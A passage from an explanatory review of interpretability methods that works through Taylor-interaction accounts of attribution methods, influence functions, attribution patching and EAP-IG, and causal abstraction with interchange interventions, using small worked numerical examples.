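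aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ψ(j) + Σ_S wᵢ,S J(S)

where the weights are the fractions of each effect that variable i receives. Like Lundberg and Lee's additive form, the formula alone excludes almost nothing. What makes it informative is that each method has a fixed rule for its weights.

### Checking the weights by hand

The running example is already a polynomial, and its baseline is zero. The term x₁ is an independent effect worth 1, and x₁²x₂ is an interaction worth 2. Four of the earlier methods all credit x₁ with its independent effect and differ only in what they do with the interaction:

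| Method | Interaction credited to x₁ | Interaction credited to x₂ | Total credited | Final scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 and 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 7/3 and 2/3 |
| Gradient×input | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 and 2 |

Occlusion credits the whole interaction to each variable, because removing either one destroys it. The Shapley value splits it equally between them, and Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents, 2 and 1.

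Gradient×input counts the interaction three times because the interaction's exponents add up to 3. Differentiating a term with respect to a variable brings down that variable's exponent, κᵢ, so multiplying by the variable gives κᵢ times the original term. Integrated Gradients divides this result by the sum of the term's exponents, which removes the overcounting.

The first three rows match the weights in the 2023 paper, but the last does not. Deng and colleagues state that gradient×input allocates only a first-order independent effect. If we expand the model at the baseline, those effects are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but the method returns 5 and 2. Their proof for this method expands the model at the input, where the first-order effects are 5 and 2. The theorem is true, but its effects are different from those in the theorems on occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. Gradient×input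 divides the same effects as these methods only if we use the exponent rule in place of the paper's weights.

### Three principles and fourteen methods

Deng and colleagues used the framework to judge the methods as well as describe them. They proposed three principles:

- Low approximation error: the effects that a method allocates cover almost all of the output.
- No unrelated allocation: each effect goes only to the variables involved in it.
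- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect add up to that effect.

The table groups the fourteen methods by their weights. Prediction Difference averages occlusion over several baselines, and Expected Gradients does the same with Integrated Gradients. The LRP methods are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Deep Taylor is a special case of LRP-αβ. Deep SHAP applies the Shapley value layer by layer.

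| Methods | What a variable receives | Low error | No unrelated allocation | Complete allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient×input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε | Its first-order effect only | no | yes | yes |
| Occlusion, Prediction Difference | Its independent effect and all of every interaction it is in | yes | yes | no |
| Occlusion by patches | Every effect that involves any pixel in its patch | yes | no | no |
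| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | A share of its own effects and of some interactions between other variables | yes | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | Its independent effect and a share of interactions set by exponents | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP | Its independent effect and an equal share of interactions | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | Its independent effect and shares that depend on which variables push the output up or down | yes | yes | yes |

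Six methods meet all three principles. The first group passes in the complete allocation column, although according to the paper these methods allocate no interactions. That makes sense only if the principle covers just the effects that a method allocates at all.

The unification also doesn't cover all fourteen methods in full. For DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP, LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, the theorems describe only a single step from one layer to the previous one. DeepLIFT Rescale and Integrated Gradients have the same weights within such a step, but their scores across a whole network can still differ. To fit Grad-CAM, the analysis treats activations in a late layer as the input variables and drops the method's last operation, which sets negative scores to zero.

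The mathematics also assumes a smooth model. Networks that replace negative numbers with zero are not smooth, so Deng and colleagues analyse smooth substitutes for them. Even a smooth function's Taylor series can fail to converge. For example, the series around zero for the sigmoid, a common activation function, converges only for inputs between −π and π. Harsanyi dividends don't require derivatives, so the results for occlusion and the Shapley value hold for any network.

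Deng and colleagues kept only the first- and second-order terms in their formulas and compared the predicted scores with the actual scores of seven methods. On a small sigmoid network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the average error was at most 2.69%. But they made each baseline by adding random noise to the input, while in practice a baseline is often a black image.

In an earlier version of the work, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) found much larger errors on a convolutional network, about 13% for occlusion and 40% for Integrated Gradients. They traced these larger errors to the short Taylor expansion, which approximated that network poorly. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it means that the effects are hard to compute for even moderately complex models.

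### Why should these principles define faithfulness?

Together, the principles require an explanation to count every effect once and attribute it to the right variables. An example from the 2023 paper shows why this is reasonable. A model recognises study rooms with the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the output is 5. Occlusion gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp, a total of 9, because it counts the joint effect three times. It would count an interaction among a hundred pixels a hundred times. Reading these scores as shares of the output would therefore be badly misleading.

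But each occlusion score measures exactly how the output changes when that object is removed. Removing the desk from this room lowers the output by 2, while the desk's Shapley value is 2/3. If faithfulness means matching what the model does, it is odd to call the occlusion score unfaithful and the Shapley value faithful. Complete allocation is a requirement for scores that are meant to divide a total, and occlusion scores are not.

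The ban on unrelated allocation is easier to accept, since crediting a variable with an effect it has no part in looks like a mistake. But whether a method violates the ban depends on what counts as a variable. Patch occlusion violates it when the variables are pixels, because it gives every pixel in a patch the same score, including pixels that have no effect. Treating each patch as a single variable removes the violation, because the method is then ordinary occlusion.

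The principles are also too weak to determine a single explanation. On the running example, they require only that the shares of the interaction add up to 2. They allow giving all of it to x₁, which produces scores of 3 and 0. They also allow an unreasonable division that gives −2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, which produces scores of −1 and 4. Choosing one division requires a further rule, such as the symmetry axiom or the exponent rule.

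Both have drawbacks. The exponent rule depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose the model receives v, the cube root of x₂, and cubes it internally. The interaction is now x₁²v³ and is still worth 2, but Integrated Gradients gives x₁ only 2/5 of it, down from 2/3. The Shapley value does not change, because it uses only each input's actual value and its baseline. Its drawback is that it ignores how the model behaves between those values.

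Deng and colleagues write that meeting the principles does not make a method ideal. In their survey, they describe such principles as tools for ruling methods out and say there is no way yet to verify that a method is faithful. The case of occlusion suggests that even ruling a method out requires agreement about what its scores are for.

### What depends on the baseline

The word "independent" suggests a property of the model, but an independent effect exists only relative to a baseline. In the running example, we can keep x₁'s baseline at 0 and move x₂'s:

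| Baseline of x₂ | Independent effect of x₁ | Interaction | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 and 0 |

The model and the input are the same in every row. As the baseline of x₂ approaches x₂'s actual value, the interaction turns into an independent effect of x₁. A method can therefore produce three different results even if it divides the effects perfectly in all three cases.

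As in the last row, any variable whose actual value equals its baseline gets zero from occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, because every term that contains it vanishes. Deng and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that with a black baseline, black pixels get zero even when they make up the object in the picture. In 2023, Deng and colleagues suggested that the Shapley value may suit images better than Integrated Gradients, which can favour bright pixels. The Shapley value may divide interactions better, but it still gives black pixels zero when the baseline is black.

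In 2020 the third principle was an unbiased baseline, meaning one that is about equally far from the input in every variable. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) extended the framework to fourteen methods and kept this principle. The 2023 list replaces it with complete allocation. In 2020 Integrated Gradients failed the baseline principle, and only Expected Gradients met all three. In 2023 both met every principle, although neither method had changed.

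The point at which one expands the model matters too. In 2020 the expansion point was usually the input. Expanding the running example at (1, 2) gives independent effects of 3 and 2 and an interaction of −2, which again add up to 3. Occlusion's scores are also 3 and 2, so they now seem to match the independent effects and leave out the interaction. Deng and colleagues accordingly criticised occlusion for ignoring interactions, and three years later they criticised it for counting them repeatedly. The scores don't add up to the output either way, but whether they overcount or leave out the interaction depends on how one writes the function.

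### The map of overlapping families

Taylor interactions are one of several frameworks that rewrite methods in a common form. Deng and colleagues list seven in their survey and show which methods belong to each. The other six are additive explanations (Lundberg and Lee's), feature removal (Covert and colleagues'), game theory, path integrals, modified gradient×input and nonnegative backpropagation. A path integral adds up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. Modified gradient×input replaces the derivatives of activation functions with other rules, and nonnegative backpropagation passes scores back through layers using only weights that are zero or positive.

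| Method | Families | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | Additive, game theory, path integral, removal, Taylor | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Modified gradient×input, game theory, path integral, Taylor | 4 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | Additive, modified gradient×input, Taylor | 3 |
| LRP-ε | Additive, modified gradient×input, Taylor | 3 |
| Occlusion | Removal, Taylor | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | Nonnegative backpropagation | 1 |

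Deng and colleagues argue that a method belonging to many families is more likely to be theoretically sound, because it probably captures something the different perspectives share. They recommend Shapley-based methods partly for this reason.

The number of families a method belongs to is weak evidence, because the families are not independent. The game-theoretic formula averages the effect of adding a variable to sets of others. This average is also one of the summaries in the removal framework, so the Shapley value belongs to both families for much the same reason. The count also depends on which frameworks the survey includes. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad belong to none of the seven, but both would belong to one if the survey included Han and colleagues' framework.

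Belonging to a family can even count against a method. Sixt and colleagues proved that multiplying many nonnegative matrices together, as methods in the nonnegative family do, pushes the scores towards one nearly fixed pattern, regardless of the network's output or its later layers. Deng and colleagues themselves caution that fitting many families does not guarantee faithfulness in practice.

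## Whether the same calculations cover training data and internal components

The unifications so far concern scores for input variables. A model's output also depends on its training examples and its internal components, and researchers have separate methods for scoring each. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that all three kinds of attribution use the same techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Two of its four authors, Han and Lakkaraju, also wrote the paper on local function approximation. The group presented an earlier version, *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025), at a workshop.

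Their main evidence is a table that sorts several dozen methods by technique, rather than a proof. They only hypothesize that function approximation might also unify the methods for training data and for components. However, we can make much of the correspondence exact with one definition. Let N be the full set of things to score, and let v(S) be the output for a test input when only the things in S are present. The first row below defines v(S) in each case, and the other rows show the matching methods.

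| | Input variables | Training examples | Components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v(S) | Output with the variables outside S at their baseline | Output of a new model trained only on S | Output with the components outside S switched off |
| Remove one | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Component ablation |
| Average over sets | Shapley value | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Fit a linear function | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |
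| Multiply a gradient by a change | Gradient×input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |

### Removing, averaging and fitting

Occlusion, leave-one-out retraining and component ablation all compute

v(N) − v(N without i)

They also all miss the effect of things that duplicate each other. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two things is present, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing only one doesn't change the output, so each scores zero. These could be two occurrences of the same word, two near-identical training examples or two attention heads that do the same job.

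The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. For n things, its formula is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. (Zhang and colleagues print it without the factor 1/n, which would make the scores add up to n times the change in output.) Data Shapley uses the same formula with the performance of a model trained on S as v(S), and Neuron Shapley uses it for parts of a network.

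LIME, datamodels and COAR choose weights so that

v(S) ≈ w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over all i in S

LIME fits a linear function to a model's outputs on masked inputs. Datamodeling fits one to the outputs of many models, each trained on a different subset of the data. COAR fits one to the outputs of a single model with different sets of its components ablated.

Theorems about v also carry over. Lundberg and Lee's proof that certain weights make a regression return Shapley values does not depend on what the players are, so fitting a datamodel with the same weights would make its coefficients Data Shapley values. But the methods estimate different quantities. Occlusion measures how a model's output changes when part of the input is hidden, while leave-one-out retraining measures how the output on the same input changes when the model is retrained without one training example.

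Training data also requires more compute. Calculating one value of v takes a whole training run, compared with a single run of the model for inputs and components. *KNN Shapley* avoids retraining by replacing the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, so its scores are exact for that classifier rather than for the original network.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out a training example without retraining. Training minimises the average loss over n examples. If we add a small extra weight ε to example j, the parameters θ at the new minimum satisfy

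(1/n) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ) + ε∇Lⱼ(θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇Lⱼ = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇Lⱼ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss and reversing the sign gives the score

ψⱼ = ∇L_testᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lⱼ

A positive score means more weight on example j would lower the test loss. Leaving the example out corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted rise in test loss is ψⱼ/n.

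For example, a model might consist of one number θ, with loss (θ − y)²/2 and training values 1, 2 and 6. Training sets θ to the average, 3. Without the 6, θ would be 1.5, a drop of 1.5. Here H is 1 and the gradient for the 6 is −3, so dθ/dε is 3, and multiplying by −1/3 gives a predicted drop of only 1. The estimate misses a third of the effect even though this loss is convex, as the derivation requires. The loss of a neural network usually isn't convex, and H is far too large to invert directly, so researchers approximate it. Zhang and colleagues cite work that scaled influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Bergson* (2026) provides an open-source library for data attribution on models with billions of parameters.

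Influence functions are closer to gradient×input than to Integrated Hessians, because influence functions and gradient×input both multiply a rate of change by the size of a change. Zhang and colleagues list influence functions as second-order methods, beside Integrated Hessians, which scores interactions between input variables. That grouping is misleading because the two methods use second derivatives differently. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives of the model's output. An influence function uses second derivatives of the training loss to work out where the minimum moves, but its estimate is still first-order in the example's weight.

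### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let M(a) be the output score as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the computation unchanged. Replacing a with a′ has the true effect M(a′) − M(a). A Taylor expansion at a gives

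M(a′) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a) + ½(a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + smaller terms

where H now contains the second derivatives of M. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The two forward passes supply a and a′ for every component, and the backward pass supplies all the gradients.

Suppose M = a² and we patch the activation a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates 2 · 2 = 4. Patching from 3 to 1 has a true effect of −8, but the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 · (−2) = −12. Researchers use both directions. Zhang and colleagues describe taking the gradient on the corrupted run, where the model is given the altered prompt, while others take it on the original run.

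We can correct the estimate by averaging the gradient along the path, as Integrated Gradients does. At a fraction t of the way from 1 to 3, the activation is 1 + 2t and the gradient is 2 + 4t. The average gradient is 4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives exactly 8.

### EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to the connections between components. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so patching the edge from u to v shifts v's input by the change in u's output. The score is therefore

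(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges, and EAP scores them all without patching any.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, noticed that this formula is "essentially identical" to gradient×input with a baseline. They concluded that EAP must also miss effects wherever the gradient is close to zero, so they borrowed the remedy from input attribution and called the result EAP-IG:

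(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k from 1 to m

Here e and e′ are the numerical codes of the two prompts, and m = 5 was enough in practice. EAP-IG also works with a loss that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. EAP cannot use this loss because the loss is at its minimum on the original prompt, where its gradient is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both formulas to score whole components.

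However, EAP-IG blends the prompts and reruns the model on each blend, so the activation need not move in a straight line as it does in our example. If the activation were 1 + 2t² at blend t, the average gradient would be 10/3 and the estimate 20/3 instead of 8. In a real network, the blending also changes every other activation.

The borrowing still helped. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with EAP on six tasks with GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation patching on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. EAP-IG's circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. But EAP-IG's estimation error was not consistently smaller, so it isn't clear that the method works for the reason it was proposed.

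### How large the errors are

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP's scores with the true patching effects and found a weak relation, with an R² of 0.27. The paper interprets the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 as a sign that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are. The slope doesn't support this, because with an R² of 0.27, an ordinary regression has a slope of about 0.52 even when the two sets of scores have equal spread.

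*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the second term of the Taylor expansion. It computes this term with one more backward pass and adds it to the estimate. In the a² example, this adds the missing 4. The correction fills the second-order cell for components, which Zhang and colleagues had left empty and suggested as a research direction.

Earlier fixes accounted only for the curvature of the patched neuron. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each step. The table shows some of their errors on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task of completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom.

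| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Path average, ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |

One corrected step more than doubled the error on Pythia, where the changes in activation were too large for a single expansion. The Gemma result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a path average along the activation is exact with enough steps. An error of 40% therefore means that ten steps were far too few or that something else contributes to the error.

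### Where the analogy weakens

Running a trained model twice on the same input gives essentially the same output, but retraining the model changes that output because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Suppose a test output varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and leaving out one example shifts its average by 0.001. Estimating that shift with a standard error half its size would take about 20,000 training runs with the example and 20,000 without it. Fixing the randomness removes the noise, but then the score applies to only one run. *MAGIC* (2025) treats the learning rate and the rest of the set-up as part of a fixed learning algorithm, so the test loss depends only on how much weight each training example gets.

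Components raise a different problem because one component's output can affect another's. Suppose head A outputs 2, and head B triples this to produce the model's output, 6. The value of v when only B is present depends on whether B's output is recomputed after A is silenced. If it is recomputed, v is 0, and the Shapley values are 3 for each head. If B keeps its original output, v is 6, and the Shapley values are 0 for A and 6 for B. Input variables don't have this problem, because setting one pixel to its baseline doesn't change the others.

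Patching several components together also adds a joint effect for every pair, and scores for individual components omit these effects. Zhang and Wang point out that the number of extra calculations needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components.

It is also unclear what it means to remove a component. A training example can be left out, but later layers need a value from every component. Researchers therefore replace the component's output with zero, an average, noise or an activation from another prompt, and the score depends on the choice, as it does for input variables. Zero may also lie outside the range the network normally produces and disrupt the network even when the component is unimportant. Using an activation from a matched prompt avoids this, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that such prompts are much harder to build for natural or multi-step behaviour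 than for templated sentences.

### Methods that combine the three kinds

The follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 mostly builds methods that apply to more than one of inputs, training data and internal components. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat training examples and attention heads as input variables and run the same algorithm on all three. The algorithm records the output for many random sets S, fits decision trees to the results and extracts the largest interactions from the trees. On a set of small photographs, it found some training examples that were worth more together than separately and others that were partly redundant. On exam questions given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Taking interactions into account also let Butler and colleagues remove more heads than a linear fit did.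 These results support the shared definition of v but count against the purely additive scores that many attribution methods produce.

*Integrated Influence* (2025) gives data attribution a baseline, which most such methods lack, and adds up influence along a path from an uninformative dataset to the real one. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, follow the path that training took. At each training step, they average the gradient of the output along the straight line between the old and new parameters, then multiply it by each example's share of the update. The final prediction is exactly the sum of the untrained model's output, these products and a term for weight decay (the routine shrinking of weights during training). In a small transformer trained on modular addition, approximating the average with 10 points per step reproduced 75% of the model's predictions, and using 100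 points reproduced all of them.

The decomposition can be summed by parameter, training example or training step, so it covers two of the three kinds of attribution. Eichin and colleagues say it does not cover the third, attribution to input variables. Although the shares add up exactly, an example's share differs from the effect that leave-one-out retraining measures, because removing the example would also change the later training steps.

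Zhang and colleagues leave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) out of the correspondence because an SAE learns new components instead of scoring existing ones. Attribution patching can then score the SAE's dictionary entries like any other component, but the scores do not show whether those entries were the right components to look for.

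## The view that causality is the common foundation

An attribution score measures how much a component matters to an output, but not what the component computes. Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head holds a running total. A high score is consistent with that claim, but a more exact test is to replace the head's output with its output for a different total. If the claim is right, the model's answer should change by the difference between the totals. On the causal view, every method for reading a network's internals tests predictions of this kind, some more fully than others.

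*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the fullest version of this view. A researcher already knows all the low-level causal facts about a network, because each activation is a known function of earlier ones, but there are too many of these facts to serve as an explanation. The paper therefore uses causal abstraction to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. The algorithm and the network must respond in matching ways to matching interventions.

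### An algorithm that adds three numbers

A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and an algorithm is a causal model with far fewer variables. The simplest intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on that variable.

A researcher might claim that a network that has learned to add three numbers implements an algorithm that receives a, b and c, computes S = a + b, and then outputs S + c. To test this, the researcher first needs an alignment, which assigns a separate group of activations to each variable of the algorithm and includes a rule for translating each group's values into values of its variable. The alignment ignores the remaining activations.

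The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same place. The researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm:

τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Solve returns the values of all the variables, τ translates those values, and ω translates interventions.

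To set S to 9 inside the network, the researcher needs the activations that stand for 9. An interchange intervention takes them from another run. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. The researcher saves the activations aligned with S, then runs the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) with the saved activations inserted. The algorithm with S set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should output 12 instead of 6.

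This is activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose using the two terms as synonyms. Patching usually measures how much the output changes, while here the hypothesis specifies in advance what the output should be.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

A single correct prediction is weak evidence. Suppose the network computes T = b + c first and then adds a, and the researcher has mistaken the activation holding T for the one holding S. The same swap inserts 5 + 6 = 11, the network adds 1, and the output is again 12, so the wrong hypothesis passes. A source of (4, 5, 9) exposes the mistake, because the hypothesis still predicts 12 but the network outputs 15.

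Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It depends on how the researcher draws the base and source inputs. If a, b and c are random digits from 0 to 9, the results for the claim "this activation holds a + b" are:

| What the activation holds | Correct sums | Interchange intervention accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
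| a + b | 100% | 100% |
| b + c | 100% | 6.7% |

Both networks add perfectly, so their ordinary outputs are the same. If the base and source were always the same input, interchange intervention accuracy would equal ordinary accuracy, so it wouldn't differ between the networks either.

An average over all inputs can hide where a hypothesis works, so Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, divide the inputs into regions where swaps succeed and regions where they fail. For the second network, the inputs should be grouped by a − c. Among inputs with the same a − c, b + c differs from a + b only by a constant, so within each group the activation does carry S and every swap succeeds, even though the hypothesis is wrong in general.

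The test is also limited to activations that some input produces, because the alignment doesn't define a translation for any others. If two inputs with different values of S produced the same activation, no translation would exist, and the claim would fail before any swap.

Geiger and colleagues completely checked a larger case, in which the task is to compare two pairs of shapes and output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They set a small network's weights by hand to carry out the obvious algorithm, which compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two answers. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. They confirmed in code that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. Such an exhaustive check is impossible for a language model, so *A Philosophical Introduction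 to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as aiming at approximate causal abstraction.

### Features spread across several activations

The hand-built network keeps each comparison in its own group of neurons, but trained networks rarely do. Suppose the adding network mixes S and c across two neurons:

h₁ = S + 2c and h₂ = 2S − c

A later layer outputs (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which equals S + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the neurons are (9, 3), and on the source input (4, 5, 6) they are (21, 12). If S is taken from the source input and c from the base input, the algorithm predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. Patching h₁ alone gives 13.2, patching h₂ alone gives 7.8, and patching both gives 15, so a researcher who patched only neurons would wrongly reject the algorithm.

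The remedy is to translate the neurons into other variables, swap values there, and translate back. Here S = (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 and c = (2h₁ − h₂)/5. The base input gives S = 3 and c = 3. Replacing S with 9 and translating back gives neuron values of (15, 15) and an output of 12, as predicted. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. Distributed alignment search learns the translation, a rotation, from data. When Geiger and colleagues trained the shape-comparing network instead of setting its weights by hand, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights, but the search found a rotation under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

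They require the translation to be reversible, so that it loses nothing, but not linear, because they think a general theory should not build in the linear representation hypothesis. The drawback is that a researcher with more translations to choose from can more easily find one that fits.

In this theory, SAEs are a way to learn new variables from activations, but they fit it only loosely because their translation isn't reversible. An SAE usually has more dictionary entries than the activations have dimensions, so many settings of the entries produce the same activation, and its reconstruction of the activations also has some error. Training an SAE involves no intervention on the network, so the variables it learns are tested causally only when a researcher removes an entry or swaps its value between runs.

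Steering needs a broader idea of intervention than patching does. Patching replaces an activation with a fixed value, while steering adds a constant to whatever the network computes. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to interventions like this, which turn the old rule for computing an activation into a new one. If the direction for S is right, adding 2 to S should raise the output by 2 on every input.

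### Other methods as tests of the same algorithm

For the adding network, the main methods come down to different experiments on S:

| Method | Experiment on the base input (1, 2, 3) | Output if the algorithm is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | Insert S from (4, 5, 6) | 12 |
| Mediation analysis | Change a and b to 4 and 5, but keep S at its old value | 6 |
| Causal scrubbing | Insert S from (0, 3, 8), which has the same a + b | 6 |
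| Ablation | Set S to 0 | 3 |
| Steering | Add 2 to S | 8 |

Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen component. Changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 6 to 15, a total effect of 9. Keeping S at its old value of 3 on the second input lowers the output from 15 to 3 + 6 = 9, so 6 of the 9 units of effect pass through S and the other 3 come directly from c. If only a and b change, the whole effect passes through S, as the algorithm requires. Path patching is a narrower version that changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections unchanged.

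Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces an activation with one from a random input that agrees on the relevant variable. This swap should have no effect, and the method measures how much of the network's performance remains. The swap in the table would also leave the output at 6 if the network ignored the activation. Causal scrubbing guards against this by replacing everything outside the proposed circuit with values from unrelated random inputs.

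The causal models for some other methods explain much less. Geiger and colleagues represent ablation with a high-level model that has three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the component has been ablated. When the switch is off, this model computes the output by running the network itself. It is a valid causal model, but it doesn't explain how the network works. Geiger and colleagues accept that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. They use the same three variables for circuit analysis, where the switch records whether everything outside the circuit has been cut off.

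LIME needs only two variables, an input and an output, because its simple model has to match the network's outputs but not its internal workings. Integrated Gradients comes closer to testing internals if a researcher applies it to activations and uses the source run's activations as the baseline. Its scores then add up to the exact effect of swapping in the source run's activations, though making the swap directly takes less compute.

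Geiger and colleagues define a measure of partial success by three choices: how to compare the two results, which interventions to try, and how to summarise the comparisons. Interchange intervention accuracy checks whether the outputs are equal and takes the average. Other measures compare probabilities. A safety case might need the largest error instead of the average.

With so many free choices, it is easy to make a method an instance of causal abstraction, much as it was easy to write attribution methods in the additive form. The shared interventions are a stronger argument for the causal view. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also describes activation patching, path patching and causal tracing (which adds noise to activations) as building on the same logic as mediation analysis. However, fitting a method into the framework does not determine how strong a conclusion its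 results support. For example, patching that tests a prediction of 12 can refute an algorithm, but an ablation that only changes the output can't distinguish S from T.

### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn the causal view into a way of checking claims. They use a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised to separate three kinds of causal question. In general, evidence from one rung cannot settle a question on a higher one. For a language model that rates reviews as positive or negative, the rungs are:

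| Rung | Question about sentiment | Evidence that reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Association | Do these activations go together with positive reviews? | A probe predicts the labels, or an SAE entry is active on positive reviews |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing these activations change the ratings? | Ablating or patching the activations shifts the ratings |
| 3. Counterfactual | For this review, would the rating have been different if the activation had been? | An intervention plus a causal model of what stays fixed |

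In one of their examples, a linear probe reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. A probe's accuracy does not establish whether the model uses the information. Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that probe accuracy for a property does not correlate with how important that property is to the model's task.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things besides the rung. The first is the estimand, which for the probe is how well an outsider can predict sentiment from the activations, and for ablation is how much removing something changes the ratings.

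The second is the intervention class, the set of changes the claim covers, such as setting the sentiment direction to zero or replacing its value with the value from another review.

The third is the equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the probe, these include the explanation that the model computes its rating from the layer-12 direction and the explanation that it ignores that direction. Ablating the direction would distinguish the two. Different data can also shrink the class. If every positive review in the dataset is about food and every negative one is about service, no analysis of that dataset can show whether a direction represents sentiment or topic, but adding reviews that praise the service would help.

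An SAE trained on the same activations also provides only first-rung evidence, even if one of its entries looks like a clean sentiment detector. Other dictionaries may meet its training objective equally well. If removing the entry lowers the ratings, that is second-rung evidence, but it doesn't show that the dictionary is the only correct one. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish evidence on too low a rung from evidence that is on the right rung but still fits several answers.

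### Where the ladder fits networks badly

Joshi and colleagues put most patching experiments, including interchange interventions, on the second rung. They argue that a counterfactual needs three steps: infer the unseen background conditions of the original run, change the variable, and predict the result with those conditions held fixed. In their view, patching performs only the second step.

This argument works for medicine but less well for neural networks. A doctor can't both give a patient the drug and withhold it on the same day, so what would have happened depends on facts nobody observed. But a researcher can rerun the same model on the same review with one activation changed. The background conditions are the input, the weights and any random numbers used in sampling, all of which the researcher can record. The network itself then serves as the causal model. Geiger and colleagues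 leave probability out of their theory because the networks they study are deterministic.

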